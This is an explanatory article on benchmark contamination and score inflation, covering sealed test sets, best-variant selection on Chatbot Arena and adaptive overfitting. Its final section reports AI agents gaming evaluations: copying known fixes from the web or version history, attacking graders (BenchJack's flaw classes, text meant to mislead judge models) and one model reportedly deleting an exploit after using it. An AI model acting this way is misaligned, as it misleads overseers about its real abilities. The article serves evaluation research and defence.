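Since 1994, a biennial experiment called CASP has tested how well researchers can predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have measured, or soon will, but have not published. Entrants receive the sequences and submit their predictions before the shapes become public. Assessors who see group numbers instead of names then compare the predictions with the measurements. The test depends on nobody releasing the shapes before the predictions are submitted.

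Machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle usually split the hidden test data in two. Entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part, but the other part decides the final ranking. In many contests, the organisers run the entrants' programs, so entrants never see the test files.

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks, unrelated to the ARC science questions. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. Besides its public tasks, ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private ones, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Scores on the private tasks decide the contest's prizes. Programs must solve these tasks without internet access, which excludes models available only through an API. The ARC Prize Foundation tests those models on the semi-private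 tasks, so the companies that run them receive the tasks.

The foundation also compares public and semi-private scores when it verifies outside submissions. It accepts a new score if the two differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ partly because the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones on ARC-AGI-1 and harder on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is strict for a set of only 120 semi-private tasks. If those tasks were a random sample, a clean model able to solve half of all such tasks would score more than 3 points above or below 50% about half the time.

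Contests such as AIME publish new problems every year, which evaluators can use for free. By freezing the models before the contest and running them promptly afterward, an evaluator can rule out training on the published problems. The models may still have trained on earlier versions of those problems, like the ones found for AIME 2025.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there were no solutions to leak. Solutions will eventually appear in training data. For later models, Epoch AI could drop the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This would remove the leak, but an older model that solved a problem would lose credit for it once the solution was published and the problem was dropped.

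| Form | What stays hidden | Leak that remains |
|---|---|---|
| CASP | Measured shapes, from entrants | A laboratory publishes or mentions its result early |
| Kaggle contests | The part that decides the ranking, from entrants | Repeated scores on the other part |
| ARC-AGI, private | Tasks and answers, from all but a few trusted people | One of those people passes them on |
| ARC-AGI, semi-private | Answers, from everyone outside; tasks, from the public | A company keeps the tasks it receives |
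| New contest problems | Everything, until the contest | Similar problems already online |
| Unsolved problems | Solutions, which nobody has | Solutions published later |

### Testing through a developer's API

When an evaluator queries a model through its developer's API, the developer's computers receive every question. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the developer could store the questions and have experts or a stronger model answer them. After one run, the company with the most to gain from reading the questions has access to them, even if they remain hidden from everyone else.

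The simplest solution is for the developer to give the evaluator the weights to run offline. This protects the test items but exposes what may be the company's most valuable secret, so it is practical mainly for open models. An outside hosting company can also run an open model, as the ARC Prize Foundation arranges when the creator offers no API. The items then reach the host instead of the developer.

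Google DeepMind has piloted a way to keep both the model and the test prompts secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot, which used a cryptographically secure environment. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from the Singapore institute and MLCommons, an industry consortium. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the submission, approval and running of the tests.

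In this pilot, "double-blind" means that the prompts and the model's internals were hidden, although everyone knew which model was under test. In a drug trial, it means that neither the patient nor the doctor knows who received the drug. Both sides of the pilot still have to trust the hardware and software, and someone has to check that the output contains only scores and not copies of the prompts.

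The ARC Prize Foundation relies mainly on contracts in which companies agree not to retain any test data, but outsiders can't easily check that they comply. The foundation also accepts commercial APIs only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month, reasoning that such companies need models that work well for customers and not just on tests. This is weak protection, since Baidu is a large company and its ERNIE model could reproduce most of GSM8K.

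Evaluators can also use each sealed item only once per developer and treat it as public for that developer's later models. This is expensive, but it doesn't depend on anyone's promise. The foundation does something similar on a slower schedule by releasing a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year.

In the meantime, it treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. However, the gap also narrows when models get close to 100% on both sets.

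Tools can leak items too. The foundation turns off web search because a model's search queries could reveal the tasks. Epoch AI has allowed web search on FrontierMath, reasoning that the problems aren't public and that looking up mathematics papers is fair. But the answer to a sealed problem may already be published. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let the model skip much of the intended work.

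### Splitting one pool at random

A sealed set can also measure score inflation if its creators review all the items in one pool to the same standard and then choose at random which ones to publish. For an uncontaminated model, the expected gap between the public and sealed scores is then zero.

Suppose the creators publish 400 of 800 items and keep 400 sealed. A model later answers 328 of the public items correctly (82%) and 300 of the sealed ones (75%), a gap of 7 points. The 95% margin of error is

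*1.96 · √(0.82 · 0.18 / 400 + 0.75 · 0.25 / 400) = 0.057*

or 5.7 points, so the interval runs from 1.3 to 12.7 points.

Because the split was random, the auditor can also check the gap without making assumptions about the model or the items. The model answered 628 of the 800 items correctly. If publication made no difference, it would have answered the same 628 correctly however the creators had split the pool. The auditor can redraw the two halves thousands of times and count how often the gap is at least 7 points in either direction. This happens in about 2% of redraws.

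The expected gap between the two halves is zero only as an average over all the splits the creators might have drawn. If the one they draw puts easier items in the public half, every model's gap will be too large. A 3-point gap in each of ten models may therefore come from one unlucky split rather than ten leaks. To reduce this risk, the creators can pair items of similar topic and difficulty, then randomly assign one item from each pair to each half. They can also run several open models on both halves before publication, on their own machines, and subtract the average gap from later results.

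Any gain that spills over to the sealed half cancels out of the gap between the two halves' scores, as it did with the MuSR puzzles. If the sealed half also leaks, the gap shrinks further, and a more contaminated model looks cleaner.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Whether a test is sealed also depends on who pays for it. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says OpenAI owns these problems and has their solutions, except for a planned hold-out set of 50 for which it would get only the problem statements. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the arrangement.

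Critics objected that OpenAI had access to a test that other developers had to take blind. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI conceded that it should have insisted on being open with contributors. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that a hold-out set unseen by OpenAI would allow an independent check. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

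Epoch AI could not yet run that check because the hold-out set was unfinished. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score but said that his group "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on that set (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Even under an agreement not to train on the problems, a developer could use FrontierMath scores to choose between versions of a model, or pay for similar problems to train on.

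Later results let us compare performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with performance on problems that Epoch AI holds out. The figures come from Epoch AI's account of the GPT-5.2 Pro run and two of its other posts, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has solutions | Solved in the hold-out set |
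|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, either of two runs | 11% of 28 | 25% of 20 |

Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, and found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But these numbers can't rule out a sizeable advantage. On Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from −5 to 25 points.

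On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had not been given, which exposure can't explain. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's only about 3% of the time, so the held-out problems may be easier. If they are, the difference in difficulty could hide a real benefit from OpenAI's access to the other problems. Testing models from other companies could show whether it does, since their developers have neither set of solutions. If those models also do about 30 points better on the held-out problems, difficulty explains the difference. If they do 40 points better, OpenAI's models have an advantage of about 10 points on the problems the company owns.

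OpenAI has the statements of all the Tier 1–3 problems, including those in the hold-out set, so it could obtain solutions to them. Epoch AI withheld the 20 Tier 4 hold-out problems entirely, but they have since passed through OpenAI's website and API during testing.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to some problems in the newest version of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. For a separate collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI offers any organisation the programs that check solutions, for a fee and on the same terms. This removes one company's advantage, but every buyer can use the checker while developing a model.

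### Do private benchmarks last longer?

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., ICML 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and the paper advises creators not to rely on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful.

The comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even the best possible result for secrecy, with none of those four saturated, would have missed the usual 5% threshold in a simple count. If 29 of the 60 are saturated, four benchmarks picked at random will all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The researchers also fitted a regression that accounted for age, size and other properties, but it included only the same four private benchmarks.

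Their measure of saturation compares the best score with the fifth best:

*R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference*

*saturation index = exp(−R²)*

The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are nearly equal. The researchers calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of items, to keep a few enormous test sets from dominating the results. A 400-item test counts as having 20 items. If its best model scores 90% and its fifth best 84%, the index is 0.73, which the paper classes as high saturation. With all 400 items counted, the index would be about 0.002, or very low. Using the square root hardly affects the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% stay in the same category.

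The index also doesn't measure leakage. Top scores can converge because models have mastered the task, the test is too small to separate them, or every developer has tuned its models to the test. LiveBench, which its creators update regularly to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't identify the cause of saturation. A leak can even lower the index if it raises one model's score well above those of the other four.

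## Repeated submissions and picking the best variant

Sealing a test stops developers from reading its items, but a developer who can submit models many times can still get an inflated score. The simplest way is to test several variants of a model and publish only the highest score.

### The luck of the winner

Suppose a company submits ten equally good variants, and random error pushes each score up or down independently. The scores are right on average, but the highest one is probably too high. The table shows how far the best score exceeds the true value on average if the errors are normally distributed. The last column converts this into rating points for a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 10 points.

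| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 22 |

Chatbot Arena turns visitors' votes into ratings of this kind. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of the votes between them. Singh and colleagues put the standard error of a rating at about 347/√*n* points for *n* votes, so a standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. Four times as many votes would halve both the standard error and the inflation from picking the best variant.

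On a benchmark with fixed items, the inflation from picking the best variant is usually smaller. If a model gets 80% of 500 items right, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and the best of ten independent scores would be about 2.8 points too high on average. But variants of one model tend to get the same items right, so a set of items that happens to favor one variant tends to favor the others too. Picking the highest score adds only the error they don't share. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would be half as large.

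Real variants also differ in quality, so the winner is partly better and partly luckier. Let *σ* be the standard error, *τ* the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings, and *c* the number of standard errors from the table. The winner's score is then, on average, *c* · √(*σ*² + *τ*²) above the true rating of an average variant, but only part of that lead is luck:

*inflation = c · σ² / √(σ² + τ²)*

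For 27 variants and a standard error of 10 points, this gives:

| Spread of true ratings (*τ*) | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

Larger real differences raise the published score but reduce the inflation, because the best variant then needs less luck to win.

### Learning about the test from its scores

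A developer can gain more by using each score to design the next submission. This is called adaptive overfitting, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates it with an attack that uses only the returned scores.

In a contest with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, an attacker can submit random answers many times and keep the submissions that score at least 50%. The final submission answers each question the way most of the kept submissions did. Each kept submission is right only about 50.6% of the time on average, but the majority vote combines these small advantages. After 400 random submissions, the final one should score about 57%, although the attacker knows nothing about the subject and would still get 50% on new questions. The best of the 400 would score only just over 52%.

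The gain grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of hidden answers, so small tests are easier to exploit. AI developers don't submit random answers, but a team that keeps whatever changes raise its score exploits the test in a similar way, only more slowly.

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, tells entrants less. The organiser sets a margin, such as 1 point, and handles each submission as follows:

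1. Score the submission without showing the result.
2. If it beats the best reported score by more than the margin, report the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

Suppose the margin is 1 point and the best reported score is 70%. If the next three submissions score 70.6%, 69.2% and 71.3%, the entrant sees 70%, 70% and 71%, and can't tell that the first was better than the second. The reported score can rise only about 100 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden answers.

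Blum and Hardt prove that, for *k* submissions to a benchmark with *n* items, the error in the Ladder's reported best score stays within a constant multiple of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), however the entrant chooses the submissions. For 100 submissions to a 500-item benchmark, that expression is about 28 percentage points, so the guarantee is of little use for small tests. The Ladder did much better in a simulation of the attack with 4,000 hidden answers, where its error was no larger than the gain expected by luck from taking the best of *k* random scores. No scoring rule can remove this kind of error entirely, because some remains even when the entrant chooses all the submissions in advance.

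The Ladder also seems to do little harm to honest entrants. Blum and Hardt developed a version that automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They used it to rescore 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. In the top ten, two entries swapped places in the final ranking and three changed places in the public one.

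Entrants can weaken the protection by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden items needed to keep the same guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts, up to logarithmic factors.

### The reusable holdout

The Ladder reports only improvements. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes Thresholdout, which answers every request for a score while protecting the hidden set. It compares the model's scores on the training data and the hidden items.

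If the training and hidden scores differ by less than a threshold, Thresholdout returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. For example, with a threshold of 2 points, a model that scores 83% on the training data and 82% on the hidden items gets the answer 83%. A model that scores 95% and 81% might get 81.4%, and the budget would drop by one.

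Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold. The two kinds of noise keep any single hidden item from having much influence on the answers, an idea taken from methods for protecting privacy in databases. Requests that don't show overfitting reveal almost nothing about the hidden set, so the number of requests can grow exponentially with the size of that set, as long as only a limited number of them show overfitting.

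Language models have no training set that resembles a benchmark in this way, but the proof allows any first estimate of the score, so the public half of a randomly split benchmark could provide it. A leak of that half would use up the budget. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing that 100 answers stay within 5 points of the truth at 95% confidence would take more than five million hidden items, even with a budget of one. Those constants are probably very cautious, but an organiser with 500 items would have to test the method by simulation instead of relying on the theorem.

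### Little overfitting on Kaggle

The theory describes what a determined attacker could do, while *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined what ordinary competitors do in 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. During a competition, entrants see only their scores on the public part of the test set. If the organisers split the items at random, public scores consistently higher than private ones suggest adaptive overfitting.

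The researchers looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together and stayed close. They then looked at the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores, where overfitting should be worst. In one contest, with 24,532 submissions, the public score overstated accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Its test sets were large enough that chance would usually make a single submission's public and private scores differ by only about a quarter of a point. In another large contest, the private scores were about 1 point higher than the public ones.

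The competitions with large gaps mostly had faulty splits or very small tests. One used brain recordings from only seven people and put all of each person's recordings in either the public or the private part. Another had only 90 public items. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that substantial overfitting is unlikely in normal machine-learning work, which agrees with the ImageNet replication. This may be because, as Blum and Hardt had suggested, people in effect run the Ladder themselves when they use the test only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their last one.

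Two differences make this result less reassuring for language models. Many Kaggle test sets contained thousands of items or more, while AI benchmarks often have a few hundred. Kaggle also awards prizes for the private score, which gives entrants a reason not to overfit the public one, whereas an AI company usually publishes the score it has been trying to raise.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

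In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes, or "battles", and leaderboard data on 243 public models from 42 developers. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The released records leave out private tests, so between January and March 2025 the researchers used a program to start 5,864 more battles and ask the anonymous models who they were. They found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. Including the separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. These counts are approximate because models can misstate their origin, and the researchers could not identify 14 of the private models.

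Without the private scores, nobody outside Meta and the Arena can calculate how much Meta gained. If the 27 variants had been equally good and each had received 3,000 votes, the best score would have been about 13 points too high on average. According to the version of the paper presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the model Meta published after these tests ranked second.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the Arena twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. Choosing the better of two such ratings for the same model would add about 6 points on average. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce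 a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

In a simulation of variants with different true ratings, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten. In another simulation, a developer with weaker models on average could outrank a stronger competitor by testing several and publishing the best.

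### The organisers' reply

The Arena's organisers, now called Arena, replied that selection adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, they object that the simulation confuses choosing a truly better variant with choosing a lucky one. They also argue that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

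The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck are close. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points, but their formula, *σ*√(2 ln *N*), overstates the average. The exact average for normally distributed errors is about 14, not far from the organisers' 11. For variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 56 points. The exact figure is about 47, of which about 4 points come from luck and 43 from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

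Whether those 43 points count as gaming depends on why voters prefer the winner. A variant may give better answers, or it may have a style that appeals to Arena voters without being more useful. Collecting fresh votes removes the effect of luck but not the effect of style. In a statement from April 2025, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's organisers said that Meta should have made clear that the Llama 4 Maverick model on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reports that the version without this optimisation did significantly worse.

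The organisers also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical models had overlapping margins of error. They said their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit variants. They had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But even with equal access, readers can't tell how many variants a company tried. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asked for a footnote on each top model giving the number of variants tested and all their scores.

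### Training on Arena data

A developer also receives more of the visitors' requests with each private variant it tests. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of requests they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

To measure how much such data help, they fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of Arena data. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each copy's replies with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

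| Arena data in training (%) | ArenaHard wins (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues treat this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The organisers object that ArenaHard uses fixed questions and a model as judge, so the experiment does not show that a model's rating on the live Arena would rise as much.

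MMLU tests academic knowledge, so a model could become much better at answering people's requests without improving on it. Testing the copies on requests from a different service would help show whether they had become more useful or only better suited to the Arena. Some of the gain on the live Arena could also come from repeated requests, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

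The researchers also found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, the ranking of all four changed when one was retired while the mix of tasks was shifting, because the retired model's results came mostly from the old mix.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues had recommended a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. The organisers adopted neither, but they changed how they treated new scores. Under the policy they published in May (LMArena, 2025), if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the score was "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. The organisers also promised to list retired models and to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

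Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, drops the threshold of ten. Any model tested anonymously before release now keeps a "preliminary" score until it receives enough fresh votes. If a model enters the leaderboard through early public access, its developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. A more recent version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. It still lets developers test multiple variants and receive the results privately, and it neither sets a fixed limit nor requires them to disclose how many they tried.

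Fresh votes correct the rating more if Arena leaves out the votes from the private test. If it adds 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 private ones, an excess of 14 points shrinks to about 9. If it calculates the rating from the fresh votes alone, the excess from selection disappears at once.

### Measuring selection from outside

An outside researcher can start by measuring the noise, submitting one model several times under different names and calculating the standard deviation of its scores. Two copies are too few for a useful estimate. With ten, the true standard error should lie between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. Each copy uses up volunteers' votes, which is why Singh and colleagues submitted only two.

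The researcher also needs to know how many variants each developer tested. Organisers can register every variant before scoring it, along with the developer's rule for choosing the winner. Without registration, researchers can get a rough count by prompting anonymous models to identify their developer, but this misses variants that don't reveal their origin or that appear only briefly.

If the developer has to disclose every variant's score, the researcher can estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck. Suppose 27 variants average 1300 points with a standard deviation of 15, and the duplicates indicate a standard error of 10. The variance of the scores is 225, of which noise accounts for 100, so only 125/225, or 56%, of the variation is real. If the winner scored 1330, its estimated true rating is

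*1300 + 0.56 · (1330 − 1300) = 1317*

and selection inflated its score by about 13 points. The calculation assumes that the true ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, so it could shrink the score of one exceptional variant too far.

The most direct way to measure the inflation is to score the winner again on fresh votes, or on new items if the benchmark has a fixed test. The drop in score estimates the inflation. With 1,200 fresh votes, the margin of error is about 20 points, as large as the inflation expected from picking the best of 27 equally good variants. With 12,000, it is about 6 points. The researcher should also rescore some models that did not go through selection, because voters and their requests change. The share of English requests on the Arena fell from over 80% to nearly 50% in less than two years. If the unselected models lose 5 points, the researcher should subtract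 that from the winner's drop.

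## Attacking the grader and counting real exploits

Publishing the best of many variants raises a score even when the grader marks every answer correctly. Agents can also raise their scores by getting the grader to pass tasks they haven't solved, for example by copying a solution from the web or tampering with the program that runs the tests. An auditor can ask what score someone could get on a benchmark without doing its tasks (the benchmark's hackability) and how much of a real model's score came from exploits.

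Attacking the grader and counting real exploits can give very different results. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an exploit that got an almost perfect score on SWE-bench Pro. But Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that when the software company Cursor closed the main leaks in the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point and the newer Opus 4.8 lost 14. Scores can also be inflated on a benchmark that seems hard to hack. If the best known attack passes 5% of the tasks, no model can gain more than 5 points from that attack, but a model may find a better one.

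### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to attack benchmarks in three stages.

1. Reconnaissance. The agent reads the benchmark's code to learn how it runs and grades tasks, where it keeps the answers, and where the grader uses anything that the tested model controls.
2. Flaw scan. The agent checks for eight known classes of flaw, with the help of ordinary code-scanning tools, and records the severity of each flaw and the tasks it affects.
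3. Exploit construction. The agent writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving any task, runs it, and keeps improving it.

Anyone can get full marks by editing the final score, so the exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use a standard or minimal agent that changes nothing beforehand. It may use only the information and actions available to a tested model. BenchJack still has an advantage over a tested model because it can study the grader's code before the test starts.

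| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference answers in its files or online |
| Running the agent's code | The grader executes text that the agent wrote |
| Instructions to the judge | A judge model obeys instructions inside the agent's answer |
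| Loose text matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the expected words |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader skips a check, or an error during grading doesn't count as a failure |
| Trusting the agent's output | The grader relies on a log or result file that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights |

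Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, the desktop-computing test OSWorld and the web-navigation test WebArena. It reported 219 flaws and got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit passed all the database tasks, but the overall score stayed below 90%.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how easily it can be hacked, because one flaw in a shared grader can matter more than dozens of faulty tasks. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task. The working exploits most often relied on poor isolation or trust in the agent's output.

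One version of the WebArena attack seems to stretch the rules, because its stand-in model also answers the calls meant for the judge. A real model could do this only if the evaluator had set it to judge its own work.

### The same answer to every task

A much simpler attack gives the same answer to every task. In 2024, researchers used such a "null model" to get top scores on leaderboards that use a language model as the judge. Its reply ignored the request and contained text designed to mislead the judge. Fixed answers can also work against a program that grades by matching text. On WebArena, one long answer that includes many common short answers would pass many tasks.

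Wang and colleagues advise benchmark creators to run a "null agent" that returns empty responses, and to treat any task it passes as faulty. This check takes almost no effort, but an empty response contains no expected words and no instructions to a judge, so a benchmark can pass the check and still give a high score to a carefully written fixed answer.

### Repairing the benchmark and attacking it again

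BenchJack can also help repair benchmarks. After each successful attack, a second coding agent changes the benchmark to stop the exploit, and BenchJack tries again. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to basic design choices that small repairs can't undo, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

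On the other four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), the share of hackable tasks fell below 10% within three rounds, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, where BenchJack found no further exploits. Some may remain, because the attacker and the repairer were both built on Claude Code and may have missed the same flaws. An attacker based on a different model would be a better check.

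Repairs to a grader can also make it reject honest work. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revised edition of SWE-Bench Pro, by grading the reference solution and an empty submission for each of its 642 tasks. The reference solution always passed and the empty submission always failed.

### Reading transcripts

An auditor can find out what real models do by reading their transcripts, which record what an agent read, wrote and ran. The final files are not enough because an agent can delete an exploit after using it. Wang and colleagues mention that Anthropic documented Claude Mythos Preview doing this.

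Jain had a model read 731 transcripts of Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro, without showing it which attempts had passed. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving the known fix instead of working one out. Across all attempts, Opus found the fix on the web in 57% and in the project's version history, the record of changes to its code, in 9%. In some tasks, that history included changes made after the bug report.

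The count depends on what the auditor considers an exploit. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) counts code that an agent writes from memory of the public repair as an exploit. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) treats the same behaviour as honest work, because the model already had the knowledge when the task began. It also accepts routine commands that list a project's whole history, even if they reveal later changes. The two studies could therefore report different exploit rates for the same transcripts.

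Even a clear definition can produce false alarms. Gui's categories include searching the installed software packages for a newer copy of the code, and every model did this on one of the 20 tasks. But that task was to repair a fault in how a program is built, and a programmer would normally check the installed packages, so Gui concludes that the search was ordinary engineering. This search was the only behaviour flagged in Opus 4.8's transcripts.

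Nearly all the other models in Gui's study did look for answers, especially on harder tasks. Gui had removed the later history and blocked the network, so there was nothing to find, and the attempts added no points. An audit therefore has to count attempts, successful attempts, and passes that depended on a successful attempt separately.

Ludwig and colleagues make part of this distinction. Three judge models vote on whether an agent tried an exploit and whether the exploit helped, and the researchers then check whether the agent passed the task. When people reviewed a sample of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next transcripts, they agreed with the panel on 87.8% of the decisions about attempts and 82.3% of those about successes. The three judges were also the three models under test, so each model helped judge its own transcripts. A panel of other models would avoid any bias this might cause.

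### Removing the leak and running the test again

Marking every copied answer wrong can greatly overstate the inflation, as with the Anti-Hack score. In Jain's study, Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. If 63% of those passes used a retrieved repair, marking them wrong would lower the score by about 55 points, to 32%. But when Cursor removed the version history and restricted internet access, Opus scored 73.0%. By this measure, the leaks added about 14 points, roughly a quarter of the 55 estimated from the transcripts.

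The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a frontier model that had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved 237 of those tasks and failed about a third.

Ludwig and colleagues removed the leak either by turning off the network or by leaving it on and telling the agent to work only from the code provided. The table gives the results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages, as percentages of all attempts.

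| Model | Passed, network on | Passed with an exploit's help | Passed, network off | Passed, network on, told to work independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6 | 35.7 | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 63.9 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6 | 72.1 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

Both methods give nearly the same score for each model, which makes the estimate of 7 to 13 points of inflation more convincing. Qwen would have scored only 17.5% without the exploit-aided passes, yet it solved more than three quarters of the tasks when it couldn't look anything up.

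A rerun measures only the leaks it closes. The judges found that even with the network off, 15% to 26% of all attempts on this benchmark passed with the help of exploits, including recall of the public repair.

Turning off the network can also remove legitimate help, such as documentation. DeepSWE provides a rough control, because its tasks have no published fixes to look up. Without the network, the three models lost 1.5 to 4.4 points on it. Those losses are small enough to be due to chance, but if they are real, part of the loss on SWE-bench Multilingual may come from losing legitimate help.

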